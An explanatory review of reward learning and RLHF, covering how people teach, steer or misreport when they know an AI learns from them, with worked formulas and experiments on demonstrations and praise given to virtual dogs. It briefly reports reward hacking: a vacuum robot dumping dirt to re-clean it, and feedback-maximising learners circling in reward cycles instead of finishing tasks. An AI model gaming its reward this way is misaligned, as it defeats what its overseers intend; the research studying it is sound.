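# How people behave when they know an AI is learning from them: teaching, steering and misreporting

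## How AI systems learn from people, and why it matters that people know

Reward learning is a family of methods in which an AI system works out what people want by observing what they do and say, such as how they drive or which of two answers they prefer. Researchers use these methods because it is hard for a programmer to write down a goal well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook case in which a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

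The learner is the system that draws conclusions from this evidence. Most methods assume that people act or answer for their own reasons while the learner observes. But people often know that a system is learning from them, which gives them a reason to think about what it will conclude. They may exaggerate a movement to make it easier to interpret, or slightly distort an answer to get a better result.

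### Reward functions and imperfect choosers

A reward function is a rule that assigns each situation a number for how good it is. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) used a small one in a game to compare people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. A player crosses a board of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal tile earns 10 points, stepping on a dangerous tile loses 2, and stepping on a safe tile leaves the score unchanged. A sensible player counts all the points still to come, so a dangerous tile can be worth crossing if it lies on the only way to the goal.

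The player knows these numbers, but the learner sees only the moves and has to infer the numbers from them. Researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse: it starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it.

To reason backwards from moves, the learner needs a model of how a person gets from rewards to actions. Perfect play is too strict a model, since a single slip would rule out the true reward function. The usual choice is a softer rule, Boltzmann choice, under which people pick better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that, at its simplest, comes to this:

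P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The left side is the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c. The sum on the right runs over every option c′ that the person could have picked, including c. The number β sets how reliably the person picks high-reward options. Suppose one route is worth 10 points and another 8. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either route. They pick the better one 55% of the time at β = 0.1, 88% at β = 1, and nearly always at β = 3. Ho and colleagues divide by a number λ instead of multiplying by β, so in their version a high value means more randomness. For a whole path, they apply the rule to each move, score the move by the total reward that can follow it, and multiply the probabilities.

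Jeon and colleagues offer a derivation of the Boltzmann rule. If the learner knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best one, then Boltzmann choice is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts the rule as the standard model of the expert.

### From actions back to rewards

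The step from actions to rewards is Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward function. It multiplies each probability by how likely the observed action would be if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it is acceptable to walk on the grass, when it already knows that the pavement is acceptable. Suppose a walker who pays no attention to the robot chooses grass or pavement with equal probability if the grass is fine, and always keeps to the pavement if the grass is off limits. The robot starts at even odds and sees her on the pavement. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of that choice gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "grass is fine" and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "off limits". Her walk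 is weak evidence, lowering the probability that the grass is fine only from a half to a third. Seeing her on the grass even once would have raised that probability to 1, because she never walks there if it is off limits.

The same step works on much less obvious behaviour. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between letting it continue and stopping it, from which the robot can infer that its plan was worse than doing nothing. They also treat a neat row of shoes by the door as information, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them. People give some of this information deliberately and some without meaning to.

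### Comparisons and language models

Nobody can write down the reward function for a chatbot's answers, and writing ideal answers by hand is slow. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one pair from the dataset they use as a running example, two systems were asked if they knew who the South African president is. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator (a person who supplies judgments or demonstrations for training) preferred that answer.

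To turn such choices into rewards, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is Boltzmann choice again, with two options and β set to 1. A lead of 2 points gives the better answer an 88% chance of winning, as with the two routes. That chance depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 100 to every answer's reward wouldn't change it. This means we can't tell from comparisons how good an answer is in absolute terms.

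Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this formula. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to respond to questions. Next, they collect annotators' comparisons of answers and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. To fit the reward model, developers minimize a penalty over all the comparisons. The penalty for each one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. It is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points, so reducing the penalty brings the scores into line with the annotators' choices.

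Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert also says that reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) address the same broad problem, although researchers tend to treat them as separate fields.

### What the formulas leave out

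The formulas contain the options, the rewards and, in the Boltzmann rule, a number for reliability. They have no term for the learner, so the probability of a choice is the same whether nobody is watching or a machine will copy it.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call this the assumption that behaviour is exogenous. For a recommender, it means that a user "likes" a video with the same probability whichever algorithm served it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the IRL version "demonstration by expert", meaning that the person acts as well as possible, as if no robot existed.

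They also prove that a person who cares about what the robot does next can have good reason to break the assumption. In their example, a woman can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches her once and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more.

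If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her. The robot assumes she is an expert acting alone and concludes that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 1.00. The robot then concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own output and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is better for her at every θ from about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert acting alone would choose it only at exactly 0.5.

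The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that people in general behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still conclude from it that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if those demonstrations earn somewhat less reward.

### One cook, three dinners

Suppose a cook wants a good dinner that makes nobody ill, and minds dirty pans a little. Alone in the kitchen, he roasts a chicken the quick way, washes his hands after touching the raw meat, and leaves the pans in the sink until morning.

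A cook is teaching an apprentice who will soon be cooking alone. He washes his hands slowly and in plain view, even though this makes dinner late. This is roughly how Ho and colleagues imagine someone teaching a novice that raw chicken must not touch other food. Teaching has not changed the cook's preferences, but an observer who didn't realize he was teaching might conclude that he enjoys washing his hands.

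On the third evening, the cook also wants the apprentice to take over the washing-up. The apprentice would do it for a cook who hated dirty pans, but this cook only minds them a little. So he exaggerates, scrubbing each pan as soon as it is empty and wincing at every stain. An apprentice who reasons by the Boltzmann rule wrongly concludes that the cook cannot bear a dirty pan, and washes the pans next time.

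These dinners differ in whether the person considers what the learner will do later, and whether the person wants the learner's conclusion to be true. The standard formulas describe the cook on his own, who gives no thought to any learner. Behaviour is pedagogic when the person changes it so that the learner reaches a conclusion the person believes is true. It is strategic when the person changes it so that the learner's later conduct suits the person, whether or not the conclusion is true. Strategic behaviour need not mislead the learner, since a true conclusion sometimes serves the person just as well.

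In the grass example, getting this wrong can lead to the wrong inference. Suppose the walker is teaching the robot and would always cross the grass if it were fine. Her walk on the pavement then means the grass is not fine, whereas the earlier calculation left a one-in-three chance that it was. The action is the same in both cases, but the correct inference depends on what she expected the robot to conclude from it.

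Real behaviour mixes these motives. Milli and Dragan model a person who wants both to do the task and to teach it, by adding a bonus to the ordinary reward whenever the learner assigns a higher probability to the truth. The weight on the bonus sets how much the person cares about teaching, and at zero they are only doing the task. Teaching and steering can also mix. Cen and colleagues describe a listener who ignores a song he likes because he fears a flood of similar ones, which misrepresents his opinion of the song but signals fairly accurately what he wants to hear next week. They use "strategic" more broadly than the definition above, to cover all such forward-looking behaviour, including behaviour that helps the algorithm learn the user's real tastes. Even the woman in the paperclip example is close to teaching, since she leads the robot to 0.5, which is false but much closer to 0.49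 than 0.25 is. People's motives differ more when a system pools many people's answers, because each person may want to move the result towards their own preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the pooling works.

### Error, and the effect of an audience

A lot of misleading data comes from people who aren't thinking about the learner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes both inattentive and strategic people among those who label data, and the two can be hard to tell apart from the data alone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no settled opinion on the question and make one up on the spot. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of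 the swaps went unnoticed. People who didn't notice that their answer had been reversed were probably not using it to steer the AI.

The parameter β accounts for random errors around the better option, but not for errors that favor one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was biased in this way, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Because inconsistency can bias the data, bias alone is poor evidence that people are answering strategically. A better test is to change only what people believe about the learner, which should shift teaching and steering but leave carelessness much the same.

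That test can also mislead, because people behave better when someone is watching. A cook who doesn't wash his hands when alone may wash them when a guest walks in, even if the guest will never cook in that kitchen. He wants to look clean and isn't trying to teach the guest how to handle chicken. An experiment therefore has to keep the audience the same and vary only what the learner will do afterwards. Studies of the ultimatum game, in which people accept or refuse a split of money, face the problem of a changing audience when they tell some players that their choices will train a model. Cen and colleagues dealt with it by telling all participants that the study would learn from their listening, but telling only half that they would then get personal recommendations.

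## How a demonstration changes when the person means to teach

A cook who washes his hands slowly in front of his apprentice is choosing his movements to influence what the apprentice concludes. Psychologists first studied this kind of behaviour between people, and AI researchers have since built on their models.

### How people choose what to show

*Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* lists four features of a demonstration. The teacher actually performs the task, makes sure the learner is paying attention, and intends the learner to see the right actions in the right order. The teacher also slows down and exaggerates some actions to make the important parts easier to notice. Caregivers do this with infants, and *Moving higher and higher* calls their enlarged movements "motionese". For instance, a slow or curved reach makes it clearer which object the hand is heading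 for.

The psychologists Csibra and Gergely proposed an influential account of why this works, called the theory of natural pedagogy. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* (Mattos and Hinzen, 2015) divides the theory into three parts. Infants notice signals, such as eye contact, that somebody is addressing them. They then expect that person to refer to something. Finally, they assume that what they learn applies to other things of the same kind as well as the object in front of them.

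The role of eye contact is in dispute. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze after she made eye contact and also after she shivered while looking down, but not when she looked down and did nothing else to catch their attention. Szufnarowska and colleagues conclude that a central part of the theory is false. The models of teaching in this section don't depend on this dispute, because they assume only a teacher who can guess what an observer will infer and choose actions accordingly.

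Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned that guess into a formula. They compare teaching with two simpler ways of choosing examples. In "weak sampling", somebody picks any object at random and labels it, perhaps pointing at a desk and saying that it is not a cat. In "strong sampling", somebody picks at random from the things that fit the concept, so if five things fit, each has a probability of 1/5. A teacher instead looks for the example that will do most to convince the learner of the right concept.

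Suppose a learner knows that a rule is either "even numbers" or "multiples of four", thinks the two equally likely, and assumes that each example is drawn at random from the numbers 1 to 10 that fit the rule (strong sampling). Five of those numbers are even and two are multiples of four. If the learner sees a 4, the probability of "even numbers" is (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/2), or 29%. If the learner sees a 6, the probability is 100%, because 6 is not a multiple of four. So somebody teaching "even numbers" should prefer 2, 6 or 10 to 4 or 8, whereas random sampling would produce all five equally often.

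The formula for the teacher's choice is:

P_teacher(example | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | example)^α

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most convincing examples. The teacher picks at random when α = 0 and picks only the best examples when α is very high. At α = 1 the teacher picks examples in proportion to how convincing they are, so here they choose 6 about 28% of the time and 4 about 8%.

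Shafto and colleagues tested the model with "teaching games", in which participants chose examples for somebody else and also guessed concepts from examples a teacher had chosen. They report that the model fit well for rules, categories built around a typical member, and causal structures.

People also choose helpful examples when teaching more complicated material. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of characters and not others. Their examples came in clusters, whereas most learning algorithms assume that examples are drawn independently. An algorithm could learn faster by using the information in the clusters.

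### From examples to paths

A path across a board is a more complicated example than a number because the person also uses it to get somewhere. In 2016, Ho and colleagues extended the teaching formula to this case with a three-step model that treats the whole path as the example and the reward function as the concept.

The first step, doing, is the Boltzmann rule applied to a whole path. The second, observing, is Bayes' rule, starting with the same probability for every reward function. The third is showing, which puts the observer's conclusion into the teaching formula:

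P_showing(path | R) = P_observing(R | path)^α / Σ P_observing(R | path′)^α

The sum runs over every path the teacher considers. The observer in this formula is naive, meaning he believes he is watching somebody simply do the task. The teacher knows he will read her moves this way and picks moves that lead him to the right answer.

Ho and colleagues prove the model's main prediction on a board three squares wide and two deep, with two possible goals, X and Y. If the player starts in the middle of the bottom row, with X in the top left corner and Y in the top right, the player can reach each goal in two moves by either of two paths. The inner path to X goes up and then left, through the square between the goals. The outer path goes left and then up.

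Both paths to X are equally short, so a player who only wants to get there has no reason to prefer one. A player who wants Y is less likely to take the outer path to X. She could reach X by the inner path through a single wrong turn at the end, but the outer path would also require her to set off in the wrong direction. The table gives illustrative numbers, and its last two columns show how often somebody teaching that the goal is X would take each path.

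| Path | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's probability for X | Teacher at α = 1 | Teacher at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer path to X | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 49% | 69% |
| Inner path to X | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 47% | 31% |
| Inner path to Y | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 3% | about 0% |
| Outer path to Y | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 1% | about 0% |

The observer's probability for the outer path is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.01), or 0.98. For the inner path it is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.03), or 0.94. At α = 1, the teacher hardly acts on this small difference. Raising both numbers to the power of 20 gives a ratio of about 2.2 to 1, so the teacher takes the outer path 69% of the time. The proof holds for any α above zero, but the size of the effect depends heavily on α.

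The model also predicts that when extra moves carry no penalty, a teacher may repeat an informative move, which Ho and colleagues call "looping". This looks pointless, but each repetition strengthens the evidence. Suppose one step is three times as likely when the goal is X as when it is Y, and the step back to repeat it is equally likely for either goal. An observer who started at even odds would favour X by 3 to 1 after one informative step, 9 to 1 after two and 27 to 1 after three.

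The showing formula oddly omits the teacher's own reward. A path counts as good if it convinces the observer, however little reward the teacher gets from it. The researchers kept the paths realistic by leaving out very long ones and ones that nobody doing the task would plausibly take.

### Teaching with goals and coloured tiles

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The first used a board with three possible goals, and the researchers analyzed data from 59 of its 60 participants. Everyone first searched for the reward without being told where it was. The researchers then told both groups its location. They paid the "Do" group a bonus for reaching the reward. They asked the "Show" group to show a partner where it was, and paid them a bonus based on how well the partner did after seeing their moves.

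People could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first would also suit somebody heading for a different goal, so going up first showed the intended goal more clearly. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people arrived by the clearer route. In three rounds per goal, people in the Show group did so 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 in the Do group.

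These results clearly show that people changed their paths, but they are weaker evidence that the change helped anyone. The partner could identify the goal by seeing which one the player reached, so the clearer route that people in the Show group took gave the partner little or no extra information. The Show group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, where the model predicted no difference between the groups. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to signal that they were heading directly for the goal.

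The other experiment used the coloured-tile game from the previous section. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, which makes eight possible reward functions. The extra information mattered here because a partner would have to cross a different board with the same colours, and a player who took the shortest route might never step on some of the safe colours.

All 60 participants first practised as learners. For each of the eight reward functions, they discovered by trial and error which colours were safe and then used that knowledge on a new board. The researchers then split them into Do and Show groups and told both groups which colours were safe. They told only the Show group that a partner would watch their moves, and that the partner's points on the new board would count towards their bonus. The researchers analysed data from 58 of the 60 participants, 29 in each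 group.

People in the Do group took efficient routes, while people in the Show group wandered in ways the model predicted. The Show group visited a wider variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, which everybody knew were safe. They also went back and forth where two safe colours met. On average they revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 in the Do group.

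The two groups won about the same number of points, but the rules of the game almost guaranteed this. Players lost no points for extra steps, so they could circle on safe tiles for as long as they liked. A reviewer of the draft by Ho and colleagues also noted that the longer paths were no worse than the shorter ones. The experiment therefore shows how people teach when teaching doesn't lower their score, but it shows little about what they would give up to teach.

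Another reviewer asked whether people in the Show group were simply behaving more randomly, which would also lead them to visit more colours and revisit more squares. The equal scores count against this, since somebody wandering at random should step on more dangerous tiles. The published paper also compared the showing model with a model of somebody doing the task, with the amount of randomness adjusted to fit the data. The doing model fit the Show group worse than the showing model did, even though it was allowed more randomness for the Show group than for the Do group on four of the eight reward functions.

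For the Show group, the fitted value of α was 1 for five of the eight reward functions, and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three, so the worked example's value of 20 is at the top of the range. Most of the fits describe teachers who lean towards informative paths but often take others.

Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm, which assumed that the person was only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the Show group's paths than from the Do group's. So teaching can help an AI learn even when the AI isn't designed to account for teaching.

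However, the researchers had set up the algorithm so that no colour could be worth more than zero. Without that limit, it might have inferred from all the looping on orange tiles that people like orange, which would be the same mistake as inferring that the cook enjoys washing his hands. The result shows that a naive learner can benefit from teaching when its starting assumptions rule out that mistake.

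### Planning for points and beliefs together

A teacher usually wants to get the job done as well as teach it. Someone tying a child's shoes, for example, wants the shoes tied but also wants the child to learn how. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) model both aims in *Communication in Action*. They call acting on the world "instrumental" planning and acting on an observer's mind "belief-directed" planning.

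In this model, the demonstrator keeps track of her position on the board and what the observer believes. Every move changes her position and may also change the observer's beliefs. Stepping on an orange tile, for example, moves her one square and makes the observer more confident that orange is safe. She still values points, but she also values the observer having correct beliefs. She can plan ahead as in any other game, except that each state includes the observer's beliefs as well as her position. If she gives no weight to those beliefs, the model reduces to ordinary doing.

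This fills the gap in the 2016 formula. A teacher can now weigh the benefit of a clarifying detour against what she would lose by taking it, and she can stop teaching once the observer has understood.

Ordinary doing is a special case of the larger model, so the researchers could test whether the extra parts helped explain people's paths in the coloured-tile game. They fitted both models to each person's paths. The larger model has three more adjustable numbers per person, so it will always fit at least slightly better. If those numbers captured nothing real, a standard measure of the improvement would average about 3 per person. It averaged 3.47 in the Do group, close to what chance would give, and 13.50 in the Show group.

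Planning over an observer's beliefs helps explain what people did when they were teaching, but not when they were only playing. How much it helped varied a lot within the Show group, with a standard deviation of 8.78, so some people told to teach probably did little of it.

This part of the 2020 paper is probably not an independent replication. It reports the same task, with 60 people recruited and 58 kept, and describes the 2016 conference paper as a preliminary version of the work. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, also reused earlier demonstrations. The later papers explain the tile data better and add evidence that human observers learn more from the Show group's paths, but they do not show that a new group of people would play the tile game the same way.

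### Taking a risk to make a point

The new demonstrations in the 2020 paper come from an experiment about how tiles on a board work rather than how many points they are worth. Players crossed the board to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next square. They did this three-quarters of the time in rounds with strong jumpers and a quarter of the time in rounds with weak ones.

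Of the 80 participants, 39 were in the Do group and 41 in the Show group. The researchers told both groups whether the jumpers were strong or weak. People in the Show group also knew that a partner would watch them and then say which. They won 50 points if the partner was right and lost 50 if the partner was wrong.

The simplest way to teach a partner how strong the jumpers are is to jump a lot, so that the partner can count how often it works. A player can also teach this more cleverly, through her choice of route. Suppose she can jump over a red tile or walk around it, which takes five extra steps. With strong jumpers, the jump lands on red one time in four and loses 2.5 points on average, so jumping is better. With weak jumpers, it lands on red three times in four and loses 7.5 points on average, so walking is better. A player who tries the jump therefore reveals that she believes the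 jumpers are strong.

This signal can work even when the jump fails. An observer who only counts outcomes would lower the probability that the jumpers are strong from 50% to 25% after a failed jump. An observer who also considers the player's intent might expect people to try such a jump 80% of the time with strong jumpers and 10% of the time with weak ones. The probability of trying and failing is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 if the jumpers are strong, and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 if they are weak. For this observer, the failed jump raises the probability of "strong" from 50% to 73%.

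If partners only count outcomes, a teacher should make extra jumps but has no reason to aim them at the risky red tiles, because a harmless jump is just as informative. Risky jumps are worth making if partners think about intentions. Ho and colleagues simulated both kinds of teacher, and only those who expected partners to think about intentions took more risky jumps than someone just doing the task.

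Real participants in the Show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those in the Do group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This is the best evidence in these papers that people teach by anticipating how an observer will interpret their aims. Neither random behaviour nor a general habit of making movements bigger or more frequent would explain it well.

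It also shows that people will give up points to teach, which the task with coloured tiles could not show. But the sacrifice was small compared with the possible reward. A right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so raising the partner's chance of being right by 10 percentage points was worth 10 points. That is more than the average loss from any single risky jump.

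In this experiment, the belief-directed model also fit the Do group better than the model of ordinary doing did, although the improvement was far smaller than in the Show group. Either some people signal a little even when nobody has asked them to, or the model's extra parameters capture some habit unrelated to teaching.

### How far the results reach

Together, the three sets of demonstrations come from 197 people recruited online, who all played on small boards with a few kinds of tile. In every experiment, the participants first practised the task as the learner, so they knew what a learner would find confusing, whereas people who train an AI system have seldom been in its position.

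Unlike the Do groups, the Show groups had an audience, instructions that mentioned a partner, and money that depended on that partner's success. The difference between the groups therefore can't separate a wish to teach from the effect of having an audience. The form of the changes points to teaching, because wanting to look good in front of a partner might make someone play more carefully but probably wouldn't make her jump towards a red tile.

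The bonuses gave people a direct reason to be informative, which an annotator on a fixed wage doesn't have. We don't know from these experiments how much people would teach if they gained nothing from it.

The partners were also human, and nobody seems to have repeated the Do and Show comparison with a machine as the learner. The closest evidence comes from studies in which every participant teaches a robot and the researchers vary the robot's behavior.

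In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) asked 59 adults with little or no experience of robots to teach eight everyday actions to a full-size humanoid. For some actions, such as hanging up a phone, only the end position matters, while for others, such as wiping a window, the movement itself matters. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the whole movement or moved the object straight to its final position. The robot was following a script and learned nothing, but the participants didn't know that.

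When the robot copied the movement, people demonstrated the action 1.56 times on average. When it went straight to the end position, they demonstrated it 2.64 times, and nearly three times if the movement was what mattered. People's first demonstrations lasted about 9 seconds if the robot's eyes followed the object, compared with 6.7 seconds if it stared at a fixed point. They also moved the object more slowly when its eyes followed it, at 0.24 metres per second rather than 0.32.

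People adapt their demonstrations to a machine and slow down for it, much as caregivers do for infants. It is less clear whether participants were responding to what the robot seemed to understand. Demonstrations lasted 8.9 seconds when the robot looked around at random, and Vollmer and colleagues found no significant difference between random and attentive gaze. Eye movement alone may be enough to make people slow down.

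More informative feedback from the learner can improve teaching. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), people taught a robot where to put objects while tidying up. Whenever a person picked up an object, the robot looked towards where it expected the object to go. This gave people a better idea of what the robot had learned, changed which examples they chose and made the robot more accurate. We would expect this from the models by Ho and colleagues, since a teacher who plans around a learner's beliefs should do better when she can see them.

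People may teach a machine differently from a person. *Children’s learning-by-teaching with a social robot versus a younger child* found that children teaching a mathematics game gave a robot fewer and shorter explanations than they gave a younger child. But the robot also asked more questions and led more of the conversation than the younger child did, so the difference may have come from how this robot behaved rather than from its being a robot. The study also had few participants.

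Recent work in robotics mostly assumes that people mean to teach and studies how to get better demonstrations from them. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) had people give a simulated robot arm the 10 demonstrations they thought would help it most, then do so again after a period of teaching guided by the robot. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) came closer to comparing doing a task with showing it. Its eight participants performed each task themselves, with one hand, before teaching it to a robot, but only as a warm-up. The study itself compared ways of controlling the robot: moving its arm by hand, using a joystick and making gestures.

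The control method makes teaching harder to identify in robot data. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) found that guiding the arm by hand produced the best robot performance at opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but did worse at pressing a sanitizer pump, which needs strong force. If the method alone can change the data this much, a slow or roundabout movement could mean that the person was emphasizing something, or only that the joystick was awkward to use.

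Theoretical work on AI assistants sometimes assumes a much better teacher than any of these experiments found. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a robot that helps a person place blocks without knowing which arrangement she wants. It calculates what the person would do if she were perfectly rational and always picked the best action available. The robot can then sometimes infer the exact goal from a single well-chosen move. The people in the coloured-tile game were much less consistent, so a robot that assumed perfect teaching from them would often be too confident in its conclusions.

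Whether teaching helps also depends on how the machine learns from a demonstration. As Ho and colleagues point out, showing differs from doing only when there is something to learn that applies beyond the task at hand. If the learner will only copy the actions, the best demonstration is to do the task well. A robot that uses IRL can learn from a detour over safe tiles that those tiles are safe. Many robots instead learn by imitation, which means they learn to reproduce the actions. If somebody circles three times on the orange tiles to show that they are safe, such a robot may learn to circle three times.

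## How people teach with rewards, corrections and words

The cook in the earlier examples teaches by doing the task. He could also let the apprentice cook while he praises, scolds or explains. AI systems can learn from all of these, but people often use them differently than the designers assumed.

### Two ways to read praise

Suppose parents give their two-year-old sweets the first time he uses the toilet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or he could take the sweets as a sign that using the toilet is the right thing to do. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, call feedback "reinforcement" if the teacher means it as an incentive and "communication" if the teacher means it as a message. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note in *Social is special* that psychologists have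 often assumed feedback works as an incentive.

A learner that treats feedback as an incentive tries to collect as much of it as possible. It values an action by adding up the feedback that follows:

value = f₀ + γ · f₁ + γ² · f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for the action itself, and f₁ and f₂ are the feedback for the next two actions. Praise counts as positive and scolding as negative. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the learner gives to later feedback.

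A learner that treats feedback as a message uses Bayes' rule to work out which behaviour the teacher has in mind. Suppose it expects praise after 90% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones, and initially thinks an action is equally likely to be correct or wrong. Praising the action once raises the probability that it is correct to 90%, and praising it again raises that to about 99%. Further praise barely changes the estimate. A learner that treats praise as a reward to maximise, by contrast, values the tenth instance as much as the first, apart from any discount for delay.

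The two learners behave the same way when the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press, but they can behave very differently when the task takes several steps and the teacher comments on each one.

### How circling can pay more than arriving

Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk from the gate to the bench, then to the doorstep, then into the house. She gives him 1 point of praise for reaching the bench, 1 for reaching the doorstep and 2 for going indoors, which ends the session. If he instead runs from the doorstep back to the gate across the flowerbeds, she takes away 1 point.

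| What the dog does | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight indoors | 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 |
| Runs one loop, then goes indoors | (1 + 1 − 1) + 4 | 5 |
| Runs ten loops, then goes indoors | 10 × (1 + 1 − 1) + 4 | 14 |

Each three-step loop earns the dog 1 point, so a dog that maximises points should put off going indoors for as long as possible. This holds even if later points count somewhat less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, circling forever is worth 4.02 and going straight indoors is worth 3.52. Only a fairly impatient dog would go straight indoors, as at γ = 0.5, where doing so is worth 2.00 and circling forever is worth 1.43.

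Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. The owner could break it by taking away 2 points for running back, so that a loop earns nothing and only delays his other rewards. She could also praise him only when he goes indoors. But a dog that treats her feedback as messages would learn the route from her original scheme, because she praised every correct step and scolded the wrong one.

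Researchers can use this difference to test what people expect of a learner. Someone who expects it to maximise praise should avoid creating these cycles, or remove them once the learner starts to circle.

### Experiments with virtual dogs

Ho and colleagues ran this test on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used a board of nine squares, with a path up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner. The other four squares were garden, which the dog had to avoid.

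In the first experiment, 39 people each gave feedback on 24 separate moves, with a different dog for every move. The feedback ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures, such as two scoldings and two praises, to no feedback at all, so that they could look for cycles without assuming how many praises make up for a scolding. Feedback from 36 of the 39 people contained at least one positive reward cycle. When feedback was scored from −1 to 1 per move, a six-step loop through the garden earned an average total of 1.20.

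Fifteen participants mostly praised correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the message theory predicts. Another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which Ho and colleagues had not predicted. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that people design careful incentives than for the idea that they label each action right or wrong.

The mixed scale might have confused participants, because people may think of a biscuit as payment and "good dog" as a message. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half used only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and half used only scolding and praise. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

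To test whether people remove the cycles as a dog improves, one experiment had 37 people watch a single scripted dog get better over several days. When it ran the six-step loop on the last day, it still earned 0.67 on average. In a longer version, 41 people watched the dog perform perfectly for seven days before it ran the loop. The loop then earned 0.19, which was not reliably above zero, although people still gave about 0.43 for a correct step along the path. So praise does fade, and it can fade enough to remove at least this cycle. But a teacher worried about circling could have stopped it much sooner with a harsher scolding.

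*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported early versions of the experiments with separate moves and the improving dog, so it doesn't count as independent support.

The last three experiments had 180 participants each and used algorithms that actually learned from the feedback. Four of the algorithms maximised feedback and two treated it as messages. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as messages reliably learned to finish the task. The other four tended to stay on the path and receive praise. People who trained these four did not reduce their praise for correct steps any more than people who trained the other two. In two of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise in some cases.

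In simulations, all six algorithms learned the task from a teacher who punished backward steps and gave a large reward only for reaching the house. Real participants generally had the most trouble teaching the algorithms that were best at maximising reward. They did no better when the researchers replaced the dog with a virtual four-year-old.

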